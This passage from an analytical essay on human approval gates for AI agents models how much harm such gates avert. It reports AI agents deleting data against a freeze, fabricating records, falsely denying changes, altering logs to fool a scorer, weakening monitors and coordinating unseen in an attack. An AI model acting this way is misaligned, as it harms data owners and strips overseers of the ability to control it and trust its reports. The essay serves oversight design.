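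According to SFist (2025), Lemkin also accused the agent of making up reports and user data to cover up the deletion. It may have done so, but he had complained about fake data before the deletion too, and the agent admitted what it had done when he asked. Its false statements may therefore have been ordinary errors and inventions, like the credentials that Claude invented for the GTG-1002 hackers.

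The Astra agent may have lied in its denial, or it may have lost track of what it had removed. An approver who has only the agent's answer cannot tell which, and in both cases would wrongly believe that the monitor was working. The approver could avoid this mistake at the gate by checking whether the monitor is running.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack went further and altered records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or 7 percent. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were meant to fool the automatic scorer and rarely to deceive humans.

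OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR used records OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs. METR's evidence is more specific, so it would be unwise to assume the records were intact.

Comparing agents' reports with system logs works only if the agents cannot change the logs. It also takes a lot of reading, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. The investigators caught the model making errors and accepting other agents' points of view too readily. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

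### Whether a later gate would have helped

The incidents had different causes, which affects how much a gate at the end of the phase could have done.

| Incident | Likely cause | What kept the limit in place | Could the next gate have stopped it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unknown; the agent ignored the freeze | An instruction | No |
| OpenClaw | The agent lost the instruction | An instruction | No |
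| OpenAI's monitors | A broad reading of consent, or evasion | Settings the agents could change | Only for later work |
| Hugging Face | Pursuit of impossible tasks, and unwatched coordination | Software, which the agents got past | Yes, with a review of activity across agents |

A deletion takes moments, so the next approval gate would have come too late for Lemkin and Yue. They needed either an enforced approval step before any deletion or an agent that could not delete. Backups helped Lemkin more than another phase gate would have.

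With an approval gate after the October coding jobs, the approver could have restored the monitoring before the next phase began. But the approver would have had to inspect the settings, because the Astra agent would have reported that nothing had changed.

The Hugging Face attack developed slowly enough for people to intervene. The agents were communicating again by 8 July and broke in on 11 July. Someone who reviewed the runs on the 9th or 10th and saw the message board could have stopped them. The reviewer would have needed to look across many agents, because any one agent's report on its own task might have revealed very little. OpenAI says its current monitoring software, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

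An alert also has to lead someone to stop the work, and on 27 June it did not. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the Challenger engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The rule would have required a pause in June if that alert had counted as severe, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

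## What the gates caught and missed, compared

In the cases described so far, people at approval gates rarely caught the most serious fault. More often, an outsider, a separate record or the damage itself revealed it. This table compares the cases using the four questions that apply to any gate.

| Case | What did the approver decide? | What did they see? | What happened between the gates? | Who caught what, and what did people miss? |
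|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 hackers | Whether to break in, use credentials and keep data | The agent's findings | Hours of hacking, apparently including the download | Anthropic caught the campaign. How many false findings the hackers missed is unknown. |
| Four US battalions | Company plans | Written orders and a briefing in person | Invented events that upset the plans | Commanders rejected 15 of 32 responses but accepted three that were right by coincidence. |
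| Tanks in Sinai | No armour before 31 October | Late news of the tanks | Simhoni attacked a day early | Dayan found out and let the attack continue. |
| Mitla Pass | A patrol that would avoid fighting | Sharon's request | About 200 men entered an ambush | The battle revealed the size of the "patrol", on which nobody seems to have set a limit. |
| Lavelle's raids | Strikes in response to a threat | Reports from Lavelle's command | Planned raids | A sergeant told a senator. The official reports had misled Washington. |
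| Challenger | The launch | Summaries without the engineers' doubts | Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers | The engineers saw the danger. The top approvers never heard about it. |
| Iran–Contra | Missile sales to Iran | Poindexter's briefings | Staff spent some of the profit on the Contras | Press reports led to an inquiry, which found the diversion. Congress had missed it. |
| Claude Code testers | Single commands | The text of the command | Routine coding | Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. |
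| Online errands | Plans, actions, both or neither | The plan and any actions awaiting approval | The assistant chose the wrong route | Most people trusted the faulty plans, and few corrected the route. |
| Short programs | Whether the code was ready | All the code, and checks that passed | The agent wrote the code | Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. |
| Replit and OpenClaw | No deletions without permission | Nothing beforehand | The agents deleted data | Both owners noticed the damage themselves. |
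| Hugging Face | Restarting the tests | Unknown, but leaders did not know about the message board | About 700 agents joined an attack | Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the break-in began. |
| OpenAI's monitors | A repair and some copying | In one case, the agent's false denial | Agents weakened the monitoring | OpenAI found the changes but could not explain them. |

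These cases make gates look worse than they are, because inquiries and journalists study failures. When a gate works, the only trace may be a cancelled plan. Lavelle's honest report about the Moc Chau radar is a rare recorded success. The table is therefore better evidence of how gates fail than of how often they fail.

### What closer reading can catch

Approvers have the best chance of catching an error when it is in the plan, because they see the plan before the agent has done any harm. They still often miss such errors, as many participants did in the errands experiment.

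Execution errors, such as the wrong trip to Japan or the merged twins, arise after the approver has accepted the plan. The approver can catch them only at the next gate, and only if the report shows some sign of them.

An agent can also stretch an approval by following its wording but not its purpose, as Sharon did with his "patrol" and Lavelle with "protective reaction". Such actions can look proper in a report because the report uses the approver's own words.

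False reports can mislead even a careful reader unless the reader has a second record to check them against, as the inspector general had for Lavelle's raids. With Challenger, a second record of the final recommendation would have helped only if it mentioned the engineers who had disagreed.

If the principal wants the harm, as the GTG-1002 hackers did, a gate can work perfectly and still protect nobody else. Telling approvers to read more carefully therefore helps with errors in plans and some errors in execution, but it does little about the other failures and would also help a hacker who is approving the phases of an attack.

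### A model of one deviation

Suppose an agent departs from what its principal wants partway through a phase. Some of the harm is irreversible by the next gate, and the approver can still prevent or undo the rest. The share of the total harm that the gate averts is then:

(1 − *f*) × *v* × *c*

- *f* is the share of the harm that is already irreversible at the gate.
- *v* is the chance that the gate report shows the deviation.
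- *c* is the chance that the approver acts on it if the report shows it.

If *f* is 0.2, *v* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.39, the gate averts 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.156 of the harm, or about 16 percent. This is how various improvements would change the result:

| Arrangement | *f* | *v* | *c* | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 16% |
| More gates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 18% |
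| Better reports | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 28% |
| A second approver | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 25% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 51% |

In this table, the second approver is assumed to miss faults as often as the first, but independently. Both would then miss a given fault 0.61 × 0.61 = 37 percent of the time, so at least one would catch it 63 percent of the time.

The values of *f* and *v* are invented. The value of *c* comes from the programming experiment, in which participants fixed 39 percent of the silent faults. They could read all the code, so the figure is roughly the chance that people act on a visible fault that nobody has pointed out. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, so *c* should be higher when a report clearly labels a problem. It could also be much lower. If approvers were as inattentive as Anthropic's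 testers, who refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, the gate would avert only 5 percent of the harm.

A low *v* is easy to find in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the request gave them too little information in 31 (some cases involved both). A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

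### How the remedies can backfire

More gates and fuller reports both take up attention, so they can lower *c*. In the example, halving *f* with extra gates helps only if *c* stays above about 35 percent, so a drop of just over four points would cancel the gain. Raising *v* to 0.9 with better reports allows a larger drop, because it helps as long as *c* stays above about 22 percent. But better reports should not simply be longer, since the people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied overlooked small errors in a long record of an agent's steps.

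Fatigue would lower *c* most where one person answers many requests, as in Turan's model. A head of operations who reads three reports on one job should be much less affected, but may still grow careless over many jobs. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28 percent fewer comments. The paper considers habit a better explanation than justified trust, because people who had learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. This argument is not conclusive, because comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, and careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code improved.

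The best remedy depends heavily on *f*. If 90 percent of the harm is irreversible by the time the work reaches the gate, the gate averts only 2 percent of the total. Better reports would raise this to less than 4 percent, but halving *f* would raise it to 11 percent. A company whose agent might delete a database should first consider where the gate is, while one whose agent slowly fills the database with errors should improve the reports. Backups also lower *f* without using the approver's attention.

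The model leaves out later gates, where someone might catch what the first approver missed. It also leaves out false alarms, which take time and can lead people to spoil good work, as some participants did when they edited sound plans. Finally, it gives a share of the harm rather than an amount, so it doesn't show whether an agent that rarely goes wrong does less harm with three gates than an unreliable agent does with thirty, which it may.

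### When the principal is the threat

For a hacker, the harm in this formula is damage to the hacker's own plans, so anything the gate recovers for the hacker is a loss to the victim. With the starting values, the gate recovers 16 percent of what the hacker would otherwise lose when an agent wrongly dismisses a server full of valuable files. Better reports raise this to 28 percent.

The gate prevents none of the theft the hacker intended, because the approver does not want to stop it. For that harm, *c* is zero, so improving *f* or *v* makes no difference.

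Third parties may also get little protection even when the principal is benign. If the retailer's head of operations is only a quarter as likely to act on a fault that hurts only customers as on one that hurts the company, the gate averts about 4 percent of the harm to customers from such faults.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that affected people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, since they may not have delegated the work or operated the agent. A twin could then report a merged account even if the retailer hadn't thought of the problem. Such reports would usually come after the harm had begun, though, and a thief using an agent would not provide a way to complain.

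### Signing and deciding

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to learn how good several possible projects are. If the principal succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If she fails, she accepts the agent's proposal, because it will usually do her some good and a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. The agent has then made the decision, although the principal could have refused.

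Suppose the retailer's agent always has a proposal, but the head of operations understands the matter well enough to judge only one in five herself. Although she signs off on every decision, the agent effectively makes four out of five of them.

This kind of rubber-stamping can be rational. Suppose the agent's favourite project is worth, on average, 90 percent as much to the principal as her own favourite. Learning everything about the projects would gain her only the remaining 10 percent, and it would take time. A better agent gives her less reason to check its work, so more of the real authority passes to the agent. But she counts only her own gains and losses, so she may check far less than her customers would want.

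Aghion and Tirole also consider an agent who can start work without permission and a principal who can stop it later but loses something by doing so. The principal overrules only serious mistakes, because stopping the work would do more harm than a minor mistake does. Approvers at the end of a phase face the same choice. If Hammel's account is right, Dayan also faced it with the tanks.

Subordinates may withhold information for a similar reason. If their aims differ enough from the principal's, telling her more makes it easier for her to overrule them. Lavelle's command fits this prediction better than Poindexter does, because Poindexter expected Reagan to agree with him.

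Part of the theory applies poorly to AI. Human subordinates put in less effort if they expect the principal to overrule them, so the principal may gain by supervising them less. There is little reason to think an AI agent would put in less effort for the same reason, which removes one of the usual arguments for loose control. Saving the principal's time is still a good argument for it.

If some of the possible projects would harm an uninformed principal, her one useful option is to refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal isn't one of them. The proof must be what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify herself. A database log is hard information if the agent could not have changed it, while the agent's statement that all checks passed is soft information.

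### Approvals that nobody can trace to a person

An approval can be recorded without reflecting a decision at all. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an example at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing credit. Manji, its technical lead, directed many Claude Code agents, mostly through a personal account on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. Someone other than the author had to approve each change before it joined the main version of the product.

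Excluding automatic updates, which the study counted separately, all 263 changes in the two weeks from 3 October 2026 had such an approval. But 71 of them (27 percent) rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. The lead had made some of these decisions and left others to agents. Nobody recorded which were which, so even the lead cannot now say who made each decision.

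The company is tiny, and its lead studied their own practices, so the 27 percent figure is weak evidence about other firms. But the problem could easily occur elsewhere, because any agent that works through a person's account can leave the same misleading record. Approvers should therefore have a way to approve that the agent cannot use.

### Five design choices and their costs

An enforced gate just before an irreversible step, such as a deletion or payment, keeps *f* low. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which work pauses at human checkpoints and separate software enforces the agent's limits, so control does not depend on the agent restraining itself. The drawbacks are that work has to wait for approval and that someone must list the irreversible steps in advance, a list that will never be complete.

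The agent must also be unable to remove the gate. At Bashi AI, agents used an account that could change the approval rule, and they switched off its enforcement around individual changes. Manji recommends against giving agents credentials that give access to the controls meant to restrain them.

An approval should state what it covers and what would end it. Bashi AI's approvals applied to one version of the code and lapsed if anyone changed it. The approval for Challenger's launch could similarly have been set to lapse if the forecast fell below the lowest temperature of any earlier launch.

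The drawback is that reviewers have to approve the same work repeatedly, sometimes for trivial reasons. Bringing a proposed change up to date with other people's work creates a new version, so the reviewer has to approve it again. Someone who has approved the same work twice probably won't read it a third time. Exempting harmless changes from another approval would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to decide which changes are harmless.

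**Evidence the agent did not write** raises *v* and can take little work to gather. Manji rechecked 786 changes against GitHub's records using roughly a thousand automatic queries. Of the 332 changes made after the team adopted the approval rule, excluding automatic updates, 24 lacked either a valid approval or a passed test beforehand. The causes included a script that recorded failed tests as passed and an agent that pushed a chain of changes through unprotected parts of the system in under a minute.

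Records like these can show that an approval came before a change, but not that the approver had a good reason to give it. Both of Bashi AI's other engineers said their reviews mattered when they compared a change with something outside the code they were reviewing. That comparison takes knowledge and time. Records can also be too long for people to read.

**Random inspection between gates.** An unannounced inspection can find a fault before the phase ends. Suppose the retailer's clerk checks fifty randomly chosen merged records. If 5 percent of the merges are wrong, the sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one bad merge. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance is about 40 percent, and the clerk would have to check about 300 records to raise it to 95 percent. At thirty seconds each, that would take two and a half hours. The clerk also has to recognise when a merged record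 combines two different people.

Inspectors can test the approver too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A company could then measure its own *c* instead of using one from an experiment. Sparse gating makes this testing slow. With one planted error per gate and three gates per job, twenty tests would take seven jobs, and the measured rate could still be off by about 20 percentage points either way. Someone also has to remove every planted error that the approver misses.

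**A second approver who answers to others**

In the model, a second approver raises the harm averted from 16 to 25 percent, but only if the two people miss different faults. They will tend to miss the same ones if they read the same misleading report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that overseers not benefit from the work they approve. The four Thiokol managers who agreed to Challenger's launch all worked for a company that wanted to keep NASA as a customer, so the three extra approvals added little independent judgment.

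A second approver takes another person's time, delays the work and means that more people know about it. Where fatigue is the main problem, the second person may help more by taking half of the requests. In Turan's simulation, raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 requests cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 42 to 22 percent at the best settings. When an approver has only three reports to read, fatigue matters less and a second opinion is probably worth more.

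Of the five choices, only this one could protect third parties from a malicious principal, because the others serve whoever controls the gate. A malicious principal will not volunteer for it, so a law or the company supplying the agent would have to require it. The second approver would also need to see what was really going on. Congress, for example, could have objected to Reagan's missile sales, but nobody told it about them.

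All these measures take human time, and some agents need more of it than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks. A principal choosing an agent should therefore consider how easily people can find its mistakes as well as how many it makes.

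The same paper cites a study of 86 systems already in use, which found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Gates thousands of actions apart, as in the retailer's migration, may still be unusual outside coding.

### The Singapore Consensus and the EU AI Act

The 2026 Singapore Consensus and Article 14 of the EU AI Act overlap with these design choices, though neither covers them all.

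| Design choice | Singapore Consensus | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates before irreversible steps | Yes, with human decisions matched to risk and reversibility | No fixed gates, but people must be able to stop the system |
| Limits and expiry | Partly, through checks that the agent still behaves as it did when people approved it | No |
| Evidence the agent did not write | Yes, through independent monitoring | Not explicitly |
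| Random inspection | Mentions reviewing work in batches, but not at random | No, but people must be able to monitor the system |
| A second approver | Not in its principle on human oversight | Only for remote biometric identification |

The Singapore Consensus is closer to what the cases suggest. It calls for monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, stop controls that the agent cannot tamper with, and agent decisions that affected outsiders can understand. Its advice to relax approvals for agents that have proved reliable is weaker, because the principle on human oversight includes no similar test of whether the approvers are reliable.

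The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, mainly requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Such awareness may not help much, judging by the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues.

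For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The article does not require the two people to have different employers, so the second check may not be independent.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards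 as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and running safety systems for transport. An agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would probably be covered, but one that merged its customers' accounts almost certainly would not.
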